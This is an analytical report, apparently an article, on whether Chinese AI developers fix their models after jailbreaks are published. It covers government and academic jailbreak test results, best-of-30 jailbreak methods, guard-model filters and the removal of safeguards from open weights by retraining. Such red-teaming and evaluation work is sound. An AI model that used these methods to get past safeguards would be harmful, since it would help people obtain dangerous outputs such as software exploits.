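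CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 side by side, which is the right design. NIST gives a jailbreak rate only for R1-0528, which it calls DeepSeek's most secure model. That rate was 94%, compared with 8% for the American models. If "most secure" applies to jailbreaks as well as to the agent tests, the newer V3.1 was no better than R1-0528. FlagEval found V3.1 slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Neither test therefore shows that DeepSeek strengthened its safeguards between R1-0528 and V3.1.

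TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines instead of using the company's API. The 94% figure therefore doesn't reflect the effect of any filters on DeepSeek's service.

The most detailed government test of a Zhipu model is CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. CAISI compared the model with DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and American models, but not with an earlier GLM, so the assessment can't show whether Zhipu had repaired anything. GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks against it.

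The same model refused none of ten longer tasks that involved developing software exploits but contained no openly malicious wording. A success rate based only on openly malicious requests would not have shown this.

CAISI's method picks the most effective of 30 jailbreaks for each model, which shows how the model fares against an attacker who tries everything in circulation. It is a poor way to check a single repair, because if a company blocks the most effective jailbreak and the next best works almost as well, the reported success rate barely changes. The test also uses only 30 requests, so even if none succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 11%.

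CAISI tested the American models with the filters that the public gets, but ran the Chinese models without filters, as someone would on their own server. This comparison is realistic for a business choosing a model to host, but it doesn't show how Zhipu's own service compares with OpenAI's.

The joint UK AISI and CAISI test of Kimi K3 focused on hacking ability, so it gives no before-and-after figures for Moonshot's safeguards. No public record was found of a government institute or academic group testing the same jailbreaks on successive hosted versions of ERNIE or Qwen.

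Broader monitoring gives little reason to assume that untested versions improved. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports a test using 31 jailbreak methods, where higher scores mean stronger safeguards. Only 40% of models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60. Overall refusal rates had hardly improved from one year to the next. These figures are industry-wide, so an individual company could have done much better or worse.

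### What the developers published

Developers could spare outsiders much of this work by publishing their own test results from before and after a change. DeepSeek came closest to doing this with its published evaluation of R1 and V3. Parameter's *DeepSeek flags safety bypass risks in open AI models* reports that both models scored slightly above average on safety in DeepSeek's comparison with American models. Every model in the comparison, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5, gave noticeably more unsafe answers under jailbreak attempts. DeepSeek described R1 as "relatively unsafe" without additional risk controls.

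That frank admission pointed operators towards putting a filter around the model, which is a practical remedy but doesn't repair the model itself. DeepSeek didn't keep up this level of detail. The documentation released with V3.2 in December 2025 mentioned no safety tests before release, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, though DeepSeek may have run some and kept the results private. Published results would have been particularly useful for V3.2, because its public jailbreak later worked unchanged on V4-Pro.

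CAISI notes that Zhipu reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2's safeguards. TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* adds that the company published no safety framework for the model. Zhipu has since worked with Concordia on an assessment of its open-weight models, and Tencent brought in two outside firms to review its Hy4 model, according to Metro Libre. If such reviews become routine, they would be a good place to publish the results of replaying known jailbreaks.

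Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3Guard, a family of filter models, in September 2025. The models sort users' messages and chat models' answers into safe, controversial and unsafe. Their content categories include jailbreak attempts in users' messages and politically sensitive subjects. An operator can add Qwen3Guard to almost any chat model. Its release doesn't show that Alibaba uses the same filter in its own app, or that the filter stops a particular published attack.

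We found no public release note, technical report or guard model in which these companies name a published jailbreak as the reason for a change. There are innocent explanations. A company may train on hundreds of attacks at once, so that no single paper is responsible, and naming an attack could draw attention to older versions that are still vulnerable. But a company could name the paper without describing the attack, so that outsiders would know which test to repeat. Ordinary software companies often do something similar when they fix a flaw, crediting the person who reported it in the update notes.

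### Old copies of open weights

Developers cannot recall open-weight models after release (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). They also cannot change or switch off a downloaded copy, because it can run without any connection to them. An attack that works on the downloaded files will therefore still work on the same files years later.

The developer can delete its official download page, but by then other people will have made copies, compressed versions and derivatives. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributor eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely.

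Companies that host a copy of the model can protect their customers by switching to newer weights or adding a filter such as Qwen3Guard, but someone who wants harmful answers will keep using the old weights without a filter.

Better refusal training in the next release also has limits, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers there and at FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could tamper with the safeguards of every one. A replay test measures only what people can achieve by sending messages, so a low success rate doesn't show that the safeguards would withstand someone who can alter the weights.

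A repair is still worthwhile because most people who use an open-weight model reach it through a company's website or app, where they can't change the weights. A model that resists jailbreaks is safer for them. New versions also tend to be more capable, so a stronger safeguard in the next release makes it harder to misuse abilities that the old copies lack.

Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It later held back GLM-5.4's weights too. During such a delay, a developer can replay every attack it knows about and retrain the model if any still work. After release, it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so an accurate notice might read: "Fixed on our API since 3 June and in all weights released after that date. Earlier downloads remain vulnerable."
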